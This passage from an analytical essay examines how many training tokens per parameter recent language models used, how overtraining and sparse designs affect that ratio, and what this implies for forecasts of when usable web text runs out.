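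Meta also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the average token of English text grew from 3.17 characters to 3.94. Fifteen trillion Llama 3 tokens of English therefore hold as much text as 18.6 trillion Llama 2 tokens. Measured in characters, the increase in training data from Llama 2 to Llama 3 was closer to ninefold than to the 7.5-fold increase in tokens.

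### Llama 3: three sizes, one body of text

Meta trained all three Llama 3 models on about the same 15 trillion tokens. Their ratios differ by a factor of almost 50 because the largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest.

To see what overtraining meant for the 70-billion-parameter model, start with its compute:

C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of that compute would be a model with 229 billion parameters and

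D = √(20C/6) = 4.6 trillion tokens

Meta used 15 trillion tokens, 3.3 times as many. The overtraining factor is 10.7, and its square root is also 3.3. The table shows the same calculation for the other two models.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Overtraining factor | 94 | 11 | 1.9 |
| Tokens used | 15 trillion | 15 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
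| Tokens at a ratio of 20, same compute | 1.55 trillion | 4.6 trillion | 11.2 trillion |
| Tokens used, relative to that | 9.7 times | 3.3 times | 1.4 times |

Meta overtrained the two smaller models on purpose, and reports that they perform better than compute-optimal models that take the same compute to run. It used a scaling law fitted to its own data to choose a roughly compute-optimal size for the 405-billion-parameter model.

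If Meta had spent the same compute on each model at 20 tokens per parameter, its largest run would still have needed 11.2 trillion tokens. Overtraining therefore raised the text the family needed by about 40%, even though the smallest model was trained at nearly 100 times Chinchilla's ratio.

Alibaba likewise trained the whole Qwen2.5 family on one body of text, of up to 18 trillion tokens, and the Qwen3 family on another of 36 trillion. Within such a family, smaller models have higher ratios without needing extra text. Google trained its smaller Gemma 3 models on less text than the largest, but the 1-billion-parameter model still had a higher ratio than the 27-billion one. The smaller model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter, and the larger on 14 trillion, or about 520 per parameter.

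In most model families, the small models were trained on no more text than the flagship, for which there is more than one possible reason. The K2-Horizon models, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, are an exception. The university trained four models of between 3.7 and 36 billion parameters on 22 trillion tokens, and its flagship on 15.1 trillion.

### Active and total parameters

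Most of the large models in the table from DeepSeek-V3 onwards are sparse. Each layer of a sparse model holds many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few for each token. GLM-5, for example, has 256 experts in each of its sparse layers and sends each token to eight.

Training compute for a mixture-of-experts model depends on its active parameters, so a developer can process the same text with much less compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on nearly as many, 14.8 trillion. Llama's training run took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and DeepSeek's took about 3.3 × 10^24, less than a tenth as much. If the square-root rule is applied to the ratio of tokens to active parameters, DeepSeek-V3 used about 4.5 times as much text as a compute-optimal dense model with the same compute.

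Sparse designs can therefore raise the ratio per active parameter without any extra text. Llama 3 70B had a ratio of 214 in April 2024. DeepSeek-V3 reached 400 in December with slightly fewer tokens, because it had about half as many active parameters.

The ratios are lower when calculated from total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 21. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, gives figures that work out to 15.5. The lowest ratio in the table is 12, for A.X K2 from the South Korean company SK Telecom.

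Whether to count active or total parameters depends on the question. The active count determines how much text a given amount of compute can process. But the inactive parameters also store what the model has learned, so the active count alone understates a sparse model's size. *K2-Horizon* compares a dense model with 32 billion parameters to a sparse one with 36 billion, of which fewer than 5 billion are active. Both trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and the sparse model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark.

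The sparse model's ratio is about 4,700 per active parameter and 610 per total parameter, while the dense model's is about 680 on either count. The ratios per total parameter match how the models performed much better, but the comparison is imperfect because the sparse model also had two new components in its attention layers (the parts of a model that relate each token to earlier ones) that the dense model lacked. The 20-to-1 rule comes from dense models, so neither count shows exactly how far a sparse model is from its own optimum.

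### The smallest models

Qwen3-0.6B has the highest ratio in the table, at 60,000 tokens per parameter, or 3,000 times the Chinchilla ratio. With the same compute, Alibaba could have trained a 33-billion-parameter model on 0.66 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. Alibaba says it trained all Qwen3 models on a dataset of 36 trillion tokens, but gives no separate count for the smallest. If Alibaba trained the smallest model on only part of that dataset, its ratio is lower.

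K2-Horizon 3.7B is better documented, since the university released its training logs and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) along with the data. Its main training run used 22 trillion tokens, or about 5,800 per parameter, and was followed by about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data. The 0.9-billion-parameter model in the same family was trained on 5 trillion tokens, a ratio of about 5,700.

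Those two ratios exclude the parameters that store the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. Including them raises the larger model's size from 3.8 billion parameters to 5.1 billion and lowers its ratio to about 4,350. The smaller model's vocabulary is a quarter the size of the larger model's, so its ratio falls only to about 4,670, and it becomes the more overtrained of the two. The smaller vocabulary also splits the same text into more tokens, which inflates the ratio a little. Differences of 20% or 30% between published ratios for small models may therefore mean very little.

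Training tokens also differ in content. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's training tokens were synthetic, or written by AI models. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. This roughly doubled the number of tokens per parameter, but the number of text tokens grew by less.

Some small models also learn from text in an unusual way. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that spent the first 95% of its pretraining learning only to match the predictions of Muse Spark, a larger Meta model. At each position, it learned from Muse Spark's scores for 256 candidate tokens, which carry more information than the one token that actually came next. The Chinchilla law describes ordinary next-token training, so a ratio of 1,000 may not mean the same for a model trained this way.

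### Epoch AI's trend and the models of 2026

Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman found in August 2025 that training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, which is the best-known figure for the ratio's growth. Their analysis, summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, also found that recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

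Their dataset lists 37 models released between March 2022 and July 2025, of which 33 have a ratio. All have open weights except Chinchilla. Most are large general-purpose language models, but the dataset also includes a translation model and several code models. Some families appear in one size and others in two. Llama 2 appears at 7 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3 at 70 and 405 billion but not at 8 billion. Qwen3 and Llama 4 are missing.

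Most token counts come from the developers, and a few are estimates. Epoch AI marks its estimate of 6.2 trillion tokens for xAI's Grok-1 as speculative. The figure of 29 trillion for Mistral Large 2 has no supporting quotation and is close to what the model's estimated training compute implies, so it was probably derived from that estimate.

In a log-linear fit to the 33 ratios, the ratio grows by a factor of 3.05 a year, in line with the published figure. The fitted ratio starts at about 12 tokens per parameter in March 2022, below Chinchilla's own ratio, and reaches about 460 in July 2025. The low start comes largely from two 2022 models, BLOOM-176B and GLM-130B, which were trained on only two and three tokens per parameter. Part of the measured growth therefore comes from later models no longer being undertrained. Without those two models, the ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

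Adding three models that the dataset lacks, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B-A22B, has the opposite effect, raising the original 3.05 to about 3.7. The ratio clearly grew fast, but with so few models the exact rate depends a good deal on which ones are included.

Counting total rather than active parameters lowers the growth rate for the 33 models from 3.05 to about 2.3 times a year. The rate stays at about 2.3 with the three extra models, and drops to 1.8 without BLOOM-176B and GLM-130B. The ratio rose on either count, but the growing use of sparse models accounts for a substantial part of the 3.05 figure.

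The largest models of 2026 are below the earlier trend in training tokens per active parameter. Extended to June 2026, that trend would reach about 1,300, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about half that. Its ratio is 1.7 times that of DeepSeek-V3, from a year and a half earlier, so the ratio grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 on almost a quarter more text than GLM-4.5, but it also increased the active parameters by a quarter, so the ratio barely changed (719 to 713). The ratio per total parameter fell from 65 to 38.

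SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on about 8.5 trillion tokens, including post-training, down from about 10 trillion for its predecessor, and still reported gains of over 30 percentage points on some benchmarks. *A.X K2 Technical Report* attributes much of the improvement to better data processing. It also says that the compute budget was fixed and that more data would have helped further.

Ratios for smaller models continued to rise. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, has a ratio nearly twice what the extended trend line predicts, though it was trained on slightly less text than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A few hand-picked models can't establish a new trend, but they suggest that by 2026 the models with the highest ratios had small active parameter counts and that the flagships' ratios were no longer rising as fast.

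A given ratio is also harder to sustain as models grow. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which the announcement by Kimi (2026) describes as a first for an open model. Hugging Face's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion of them as active. Matching Kimi K2's ratio of 484 tokens per active parameter would have required about 50 trillion training tokens, more than any model in the table was trained on.

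## The view that overtraining brings the data wall forward

If developers overtrain their largest models, each run needs more text for the same compute, so they should reach the data wall sooner. Villalobos and colleagues made this case in 2024, when they revised a forecast they had first published in 2022. They put the wall in 2028, but in a post on Epoch AI's website they moved it to 2027 for models overtrained by a factor of five and to 2025 for a factor of 100.

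Factors of that size are now common. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected the published figures for 257 base models (models before fine-tuning). The median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, 210 for dense models with 10 to 100 billion, and 1,640 per active parameter for sparse models. Relative to Chinchilla's ratio of 20, these medians are overtraining factors of about 52, 10 and 82. They describe typical models, but the timing of the data wall depends on the largest runs, whose ratios may differ.

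### How much usable text there is

The estimate of the data stock begins with the number of pages in Google's index. Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words, from very common to rare, and asked Google how many pages contain each one. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million pages with it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has 75 billion unique addresses. The team estimates that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens of text, or about 2,000 per page.

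They judged 10 to 40% of this text good enough for training. They also allowed for up to five passes through it, which they took to be equivalent to a single pass through two to five times as much text. Combining the lowest values gives about 100 trillion effective tokens, and combining the highest gives about 1,000 trillion. These are also the ends of the team's 90% interval, and their central estimate is 300 trillion.

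The allowance for repetition has good experimental support. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) report that up to four passes through the same data give almost the same loss as training only on new data. With more repetition, the benefit of extra compute eventually falls to zero.

The size of the web is less certain. The team used Google's programming interface, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. The estimate also depends on the share of pages in English, which is about 45% in Common Crawl but 20% across the whole web according to another survey. If the lower share is right, the web could be up to 2.25 times larger than the team estimated. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives a somewhat higher figure of about 500 trillion words of unique text, or 625 trillion tokens at 0.8 words per token.

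The stock's growth rate is also uncertain. Google's index has fluctuated for a decade without a clear trend, even though the number of internet users has risen. Old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, or Google may be limiting the size of its index. The team allowed for growth of 0 to 10% a year. Their forecast of about 400 trillion effective tokens available in 2028 implies growth of about 7% a year from 300 trillion in 2024.

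The stock leaves out private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens and that messaging apps hold about as many. Adding both would delay the wall by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use much of this text, because using it would violate users' privacy, social media text is probably of lower quality, and rival companies control different parts of it.

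### How they arrived at 2028

The demand side combines two projections. One assumes that the largest training sets keep growing at their historical rate of about 2.4 times a year. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens by April 2024. Growing from there at the historical rate, the largest training set would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2027 and 400 trillion in early 2028.

The other projection starts from compute. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* extrapolates the compute used to train more than a hundred milestone AI models, the earliest from 1952. Villalobos and colleagues took the projected compute of the largest run in each year and calculated how much text it would need at 20 tokens per parameter. They cite estimates of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, which would correspond to 13 trillion tokens each. A run that needed 400 trillion tokens would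 take almost a thousand times as much compute. If compute grows by four to five times a year, the largest runs would reach that size in between four and five years.

The two projections stay close until about 2030. After that, the compute-based one slows because it includes limits on spending. The team also points to limits on chips and electricity. The team weighted the two projections equally, which gave a median of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

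Their earlier forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), had put the shortage much sooner. It gave median dates for using up high-quality text of 2024.5 from the historical trend and 2024.1 from the compute projection. Low-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050. They warned that these dates assumed no major gains in data efficiency, and put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%.

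In 2022 they had estimated the stock of high-quality data at about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly evenly between filtered web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text could do better than curated collections. They therefore raised their estimate about fivefold, and by another factor of two to five to allow for repetition.

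Faster growth in demand partly offset the larger stock. In 2022 the largest training set held about 2 trillion words, or 2.5 trillion tokens, and the team estimated that such sets doubled every 15.8 months. At that pace, developers would need 300 trillion tokens in about 2032. The faster growth rate in the 2024 paper, 2.4 times a year, moves that date up to 2028.

### How far overtraining moves the date

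Let S be the effective stock and r the number of tokens per parameter. A run that uses the whole stock trains S/r parameters on S tokens, so it takes

C* = 6 × (S/r) × S = 6S²/r

S already includes the allowance for repetition, so it can stand for the total number of training tokens in the formula. With S at 400 trillion, the formula gives the following results.

| Tokens per parameter | Overtraining factor | Compute at the wall (FLOP) | Parameters at the wall | Years earlier, compute growing 5 times a year | Years earlier, compute growing 3 times a year |
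|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4.8 × 10^28 | 20 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 9.6 × 10^27 | 4 trillion | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 2 trillion | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 200 billion | 2.9 | 4.2 |

The last two columns follow from the growth of compute. Suppose the largest run uses g times as much compute each year. Overtraining by a factor k divides the compute at the wall by k, so developers reach it earlier by

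ln k / ln g

years. The logarithm makes the shift small compared with the factor. At fivefold growth, a developer has to multiply the ratio by five to bring the wall forward by one year, and by 25 to bring it forward by two.

Overtraining brings the wall forward by more years when compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* shows that the time developers spend on a frontier training run has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and projects that developers will reach that limit around 2027. If they didn't use more chips to compensate, annual growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would then bring the wall forward by 3.6 years instead of 2.9, although the wall itself would also be further away.

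Growth in the stock has a similar but smaller effect. If usable text increases by 7% a year, the shift for a factor of 100 rises from 2.9 to 3.1 years, because an earlier wall leaves less time for new text to appear.

Errors in the stock estimate matter more than errors in the ratio, because S is squared in the formula. Multiplying the stock by m delays the wall by 2 ln m / ln g years. If the web is 2.25 times larger because of its non-English pages, the delay at fivefold growth is one year, which cancels the effect of overtraining by a factor of five. Using the lower page counts from Google's search page would bring the wall forward by 0.9 years. Across the 90% interval for the stock, from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, the date of the wall varies by 2.9 years, the same shift as overtraining by a factor of 100 produces.

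The case is stronger if the ratio keeps rising. The formula treats overtraining as a single step, but growth in the product of compute and the ratio brings the wall closer each year. Starting from a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter at the start of 2024, fivefold annual growth in compute at a constant ratio would bring the largest run to 400 trillion tokens in early 2028. If the ratio also tripled every year, roughly the pace Epoch AI measured among open-weight models up to mid-2025, the largest run would need that many tokens by mid-2026, at a ratio of about 330. The ratios of the largest open models of 2026 have not kept up that pace.

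Some later papers repeat the forecast but get the mechanism wrong. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) gives 2028 as the expected date and says that "excessive data reuse", which it calls overtraining, could bring it forward to 2026. Reuse delays the date, because a developer who repeats text needs less new text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still cites the 2022 work to say that high-quality public text will run out within a few years "at current consumption rates". But training on text does not use it up, and the forecast concerns the size of the largest single run.

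### Earlier than what?

The published dates come from different projections, though they appear to fit the formula very well. Under the formula, overtraining by a factor of five should bring the wall forward by one year, from 2028 to 2027, and a factor of 100 should bring it forward by about three years, to 2025.

The 2028 date is the median of the combined forecast, which gives half its weight to the historical trend, while the dates for overtrained models use the compute projection alone. In their post, Villalobos and colleagues charted three training policies, one close to compute-optimal and two overtrained, and found that developers would use the whole stock between 2025 and 2030, depending on the policy. The overtrained policies would exhaust it in 2025 and 2027, so the 2030 date must be for the near-optimal policy.

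| | Near compute-optimal | Overtrained 5 times | Overtrained 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 2028 | not given | not given |
| Compute projection alone | 2030 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Formula at fivefold growth, counting back from 2030 | 2030 | 2029 | 2027 |

On the compute projection alone, overtraining brings the wall forward by three years for a factor of five and by five years for a factor of 100. The two-year difference between those policies fits the formula, which gives 1.9 years at fivefold annual growth. The initial three-year shift does not fit, because it would require compute to grow by only 1.7 times a year between 2027 and 2030. Rounding to whole years and a slowdown in projected compute growth could each explain part of the gap.

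Subtracting a year from 2028 also counts some overtraining twice. The historical half of that forecast extends the growth of real training sets, including Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, and Meta had already overtrained its 70-billion-parameter model by a factor of about 11. The 2028 date therefore partly accounts for overtraining. If compute grows about fivefold a year, the formula gives a shift of about one year for overtraining by a factor of five and three years for a factor of 100. The date from which to subtract that shift is much less certain than its size.

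The compute figures have a similar problem. Villalobos and colleagues say that models overtrained by a factor of five would reach the wall at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, which implies a stock of about 316 trillion tokens. For a stock of 400 trillion, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^27. The stock would be smaller if the wall came a year earlier, but even at 10% annual growth it would still be 364 trillion, which gives 7.9 × 10^27. They may have used their estimate of 300 trillion tokens for 2024, which gives 5.4 × 10^27. If so, the eightfold fall from 5 × 10^28 to 6 × 10^27 overstates how much overtraining by a factor of five lowers the compute at the wall.

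The team's summaries differ in emphasis. The abstract of *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, says that developers would reach the wall "slightly earlier if models are overtrained", while the post says "even earlier if intensely overtrained". Both fit the formula, since the abstract's wording suits overtraining by a factor of five and the post's suits a factor of 100.

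### Would developers choose to overtrain that much?

To see how much overtraining would pay, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer that sells access to its model. The developer trains N parameters on D tokens and then sells I tokens of output at a price P each. With the price measured in units of compute cost, its profit is

I(P − 2N) − 6ND

The first term is income from users minus the cost of serving them, and the second is the cost of training. Training and serving share a fixed compute budget:

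6ND + 2NI = C_0

Demand depends on the quality of the model and the price:

I = I_0 × Q^q × P^(−h)

Here I_0 is a constant and Q is quality, defined as one divided by the avoidable loss, A/N^α + B/D^β. The exponent on quality is r in the paper, but it is q here because r stands for the ratio of tokens to parameters. A 1% improvement in quality raises demand by about q%, and a 1% rise in price lowers it by about h%.

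The team chose q and h by reasoning about demand rather than fitting them to sales data. They assumed h is above 1, so that revenue falls when the price rises. Because the avoidable loss of a compute-optimal model falls roughly as C^(−0.15), they argued that q must be at least about 7 for a larger training run to increase profit.

They then solved the model for three pairs of values of q and h. With q = 7 and h = 1.1, the best policy was close to compute-optimal. With q = 7 and h = 2, the best policy was to overtrain by a factor of about five. With q = 10 and h = 2.4, the best overtraining factor rose with compute and was about 100 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The dates of 2030, 2027 and 2025 come from these three policies.

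The equations do not seem to support the difference between the last two. The budget fixes the total cost, so maximising profit is the same as maximising revenue, I × P. Solving the demand equation for the price and substituting it gives

revenue = I_0^(1/h) × Q^(q/h) × I^(1 − 1/h)

The developer gets the most revenue by making Q × I^w as large as possible, where

w = (h − 1)/q

The best way to train therefore depends on q and h only through w, the weight on selling more tokens relative to improving quality. Because w is 0.143 for the policy with a factor of five and 0.140 for the one with a factor of 100, the two policies should be almost identical.

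Working through the rest of the problem shows what they should be. At the best point, the penalty for limited size makes up a share

u = (β + w)/(α + β)

of the avoidable loss, and the overtraining factor relative to the law's own optimum is

k = [(α/β) × u/(1 − u)]^(2/(α + β))

With the exponents of the corrected law of Besiroglu and colleagues, which the team used, the results are as follows.

| q | h | w | Factor reported in the paper | Factor from the equations | Share of compute spent on serving |
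|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.014 | close to 1 | 1.25 | 8% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.143 | about 5 | 11 | 58% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.140 | about 100 | 10 | 57% |

The published equations and parameter values match the reported result for the near-optimal policy. For each of the other two policies, they give a factor of about ten, which does not rise with compute because C_0 does not appear in the formula for k. A factor of 100 would require a w of about 0.24, for instance with q = 10 and h = 3.4. The team may have used other parameter values or a slightly different calculation for its charts.

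Small changes in assumed demand also make a large difference. Raising w from 0.10 to 0.24 increases the best factor from 5 to 100, which moves the wall by almost two years at fivefold growth in compute. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of overtraining is hard to predict and regard a factor of five as reasonable.

The 2025 scenario needs flagship models overtrained by a factor of 100, but the strongest evidence for such factors comes from small models such as Llama 3 8B. Villalobos and colleagues point out that developers usually overtrain less near the compute frontier because it costs more there, so they kept compute-optimal training as their main case. These points weaken the 2025 scenario but don't affect the relation between the ratio and the date, which follows from C = 6ND.

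### When the text runs short

The profit model also leaves out the cost of collecting text. This makes little difference while text is plentiful, but a developer near the wall would have to pay more for each additional usable token or accept worse ones. Either would make a lower ratio more attractive. The developer would probably start to overtrain less before it had used all the available text, so a forecast with a constant overtraining factor predicts the wall too early.

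Even a developer that reached the wall early could keep training larger models. Suppose it has trained a model with 200 billion parameters on all 400 trillion available tokens, a ratio of 2,000 tokens per parameter, using 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A year later it has five times as much compute. Keeping the same ratio would take about 890 trillion tokens, more than twice the stock. But it could train a model with 1 trillion parameters on the same 400 trillion tokens, at a ratio of 400. That model would have a lower loss than one trained with the same compute at a ratio of 2,000, because its ratio is closer to the compute-optimal one.

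With unlimited text, the developer would have chosen a model of about 450 billion parameters. The larger model needs around 2.2 times as much compute for each token it serves. The developer could keep adding parameters in this way up to 20 trillion parameters and 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP of training compute, the point at which a compute-optimal run would have needed the whole stock of text anyway. It would have to undertrain only beyond that point.

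If overtraining brings the data wall forward, developers therefore risk losing the saving on inference first. A shortage of text would begin to make training itself less efficient at the compute-optimal date, which is 2028 in the main forecast.

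## The view that overtraining shows text was not in short supply

A developer with too little text has good reason to train a larger model on less of it. Since 2022 developers have mostly trained smaller models on more text instead, which suggests that text was easier for them to get than the compute they needed to train and run their models.

The argument depends on whether the supply of text was a binding limit, meaning that more text would have changed the developer's choice. Suppose Meta had the compute it used for Llama 3 70B, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but only the 2 trillion tokens it used to train Llama 2. A compute-optimal run with that much compute uses 4.6 trillion tokens. To use all the compute in one pass through its text, Meta would have had to train a model with 525 billion parameters, at about four tokens per parameter. With more text, it could have trained a smaller and better model,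 so the limit would have been binding. In fact, Meta trained Llama 3 70B at 214 tokens per parameter.

An experiment at Stanford shows how far a shortage of text can push down the ratio of tokens to parameters. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. The largest of their single models did best. It had 1.4 billion parameters, or one token of text for every seven parameters, and went through the text eight times. It needed weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small) about 30 times stronger than usual, because with ordinary settings a model of that size did worse than one with 600 million parameters.

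Villalobos and colleagues draw the conclusion about supply most directly, explaining in an appendix to their 2024 forecast that overtraining appeals to developers because "compute is relatively scarce compared to data". In the accompanying post, Epoch AI says that developers had so far met no major limits to scaling "beyond simply procuring AI chips". It adds that the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on obtaining data, and that this should reverse if data became the bottleneck.

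Kim and colleagues similarly write that many earlier studies of pretraining took compute or model size as the limit and implicitly assumed that fresh text would never run out. This is evidence that researchers felt able to ignore the supply of text, but it is weaker than a measurement of that supply.

### Meta's account of Llama 3

Meta was unusually open about its reasons. When it released the two smaller Llama 3 models in April 2024, Meta (2024) put the compute-optimal amount of text for the 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens. It reported that both models had "continued to improve log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens. Log-linear improvement means that each doubling of the text brings roughly the same gain but takes twice as much extra compute as the previous doubling. Meta said developers generally prefer smaller models because they are more efficient during inference.

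Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed the decision to stop in an interview released the same day, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*. He said Meta had expected the 70-billion-parameter model to level off, but "even by the end it was still learning". More tokens would probably have made it somewhat better, but Meta chose to use its chips to start testing ideas for Llama 4 instead. He also said Meta had not yet made smaller versions of the models because the 405-billion-parameter run was occupying its chips. Asked about a future without bottlenecks, he talked about the supply of chips, capital and especially energy, but did not mention text.

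The corrected Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of what Meta gave up. Training on another 15 trillion tokens would have lowered the loss by about 0.007 nats and taken 6.3 × 10^24 more FLOP, about a sixth of the compute for the 405-billion-parameter model. With the same total compute, Meta could instead have trained a model twice as large on the original 15 trillion tokens, which would have lowered the loss by about 0.017 nats. That would have required no new text, but the larger model would have cost twice as much to run.

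Zuckerberg's remarks don't establish that Meta had more fresh text available. Its corpus held about 15 trillion tokens, so training ended roughly when the corpus ran out. Later in the interview he said the model would also have improved if Meta had "rotated the high value tokens through again", that is, repeated its best text. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a newsletter article on the release, concludes from Meta's recipe that developers should train on all the data they have or fall behind. If Meta followed that rule, 15 trillion tokens may have been all it had.

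Still, Meta could have trained on its corpus four times, reaching about 60 trillion tokens, with little waste. It stopped after roughly one pass. A developer limited mainly by the size of its corpus would have repeated the data, so Zuckerberg's explanation that the chips were needed elsewhere seems the better one.

Epoch AI's dataset includes a clearer case of unused text. The developers of Skywork-13B, a model for English and Chinese, had 6 trillion tokens and trained it on 3.18 trillion. They used 245 tokens per parameter, 12 times the Chinchilla ratio, and still left almost half their text unused.

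The same dataset lists a single pass over the training data for 34 of its 37 models, which also fits the view that text was plentiful, since repeating data is the easiest remedy for a shortage. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the single pass listed for one Qwen model is labelled an assumption, and Chinchilla is listed with a single pass although DeepMind repeated some of its sources.

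### What the ratio implies about the price of text

A high ratio reflects the price of inference as well as the price of text. Sardana and colleagues treated text as free when they worked out how a developer should train a model that many people will use. Suppose instead that each additional training token costs the developer as much as p operations of compute. With N parameters, D training tokens and D_inf tokens served, the lifetime cost becomes

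6ND + 2N·D_inf + pD

Minimising this for a given loss leads to the condition

αA/N^α = [(1 + D_inf/(3D)) / (1 + p/(6N))] × βB/D^β

If p is zero, this is the condition for free text. Expected demand raises the fraction in square brackets and favours a smaller model. Expensive text lowers it and favours a larger one. The developer overtrains whenever the fraction is above 1, which happens when

2N·D_inf > pD

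The left side is the cost of serving the model, and the right side is the cost of its training text, valued at the price of the last token. Overtraining therefore implies that text was cheap compared with inference. If demand is heavy enough, a developer should overtrain even when text is expensive.

The same condition applies to a developer that can't buy more text at any price, with p as the most it would have paid for one more token. A developer can therefore overtrain its model and still be short of text, for example if it wanted to train at 500 tokens per parameter but had to settle for 214.

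For Llama 3 70B, the corrected law gives a value of about 2.5 for the fraction. That value fits a developer that paid nothing for text and expected to serve about 66 trillion tokens. It also fits one that expected to serve 176 trillion tokens and whose text was worth as much as all the compute in the training run. Both token figures are based on counting operations and would be lower if costs were measured in dollars. The ratio alone can't distinguish between these cases.

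Meta had particular reason to expect heavy demand. Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company probably used much more compute for inference, relative to training, than most others did, because it serves so many people. Its overtraining is therefore weaker evidence that text was plentiful than overtraining by a developer with few users would be.

The spending pattern that Epoch AI describes bears directly on the price of text. If laboratories paid little for data, p was probably small. But a developer might also spend little because it had already taken what it could from the public web for free and nobody was selling a comparable amount of additional text.

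### Small models share the flagship's text

The models with the most extreme ratios provide the least evidence about supply. Once Meta had collected 15 trillion tokens for its flagship, it could train the 8-billion-parameter model on them at no extra data cost. This means p was practically zero for that model, no matter how hard the corpus had been to assemble. The model's ratio of 1,875 tokens per parameter depended on Meta's compute and on expected demand.

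The 405-billion-parameter flagship is a better test because it needed the most text of any model in the Llama 3 family. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's scaling law put the optimum for the planned compute at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens, or 38.5 per parameter. It therefore had about as much text as the optimum required, which rules out a severe shortage but doesn't demonstrate a surplus.

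The K2-Horizon family is stronger evidence of a surplus, because its developers had more text than they chose to use for their largest model. However, much of that text was synthetic, so this is only partly evidence about the supply of human writing.

A completed run also cannot show that there is enough text for a much larger one. Llama 3 70B shows that 15 trillion acceptable tokens existed, but a run with 100 times the compute, at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, would train a 700-billion-parameter model on 150 trillion tokens. The estimates of Villalobos and colleagues imply that the indexed web holds 51 to 204 trillion tokens good enough for training, so the larger run might find enough distinct text or might need to repeat a good deal of it.

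Text that is "acceptable" for training can also be improved. An analysis on the Dwarkesh Podcast website compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2025, using small models trained with about 10^19 FLOP and scored on ten fairly easy tests. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain. Developers could therefore have had enough text for a training run and still gained a great deal from better text.

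### Plentiful text in 2024 and an earlier wall

Villalobos and colleagues say in the same appendix that text was plentiful and forecast that overtraining will bring the data wall forward. These claims are compatible because the first is about the compute and text that developers had in 2024, while the second is about what happens as compute grows.

Whether a developer runs out of compute or text first depends on the ratio it chooses. With S tokens of text and compute C, it has exactly enough text at a ratio of

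r = 6S²/C

Whether a developer runs out of compute or text first depends on how many tokens it uses per parameter. The appendix considers a developer with 100 trillion tokens of text and 10^27 FLOP of compute. The two limits meet at 60 tokens per parameter, and above that ratio the developer runs out of text first. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would use all its compute on about 58 trillion tokens and have text left over. At 214, the ratio of Llama 3 70B, it would need 189 trillion tokens to use all its compute.

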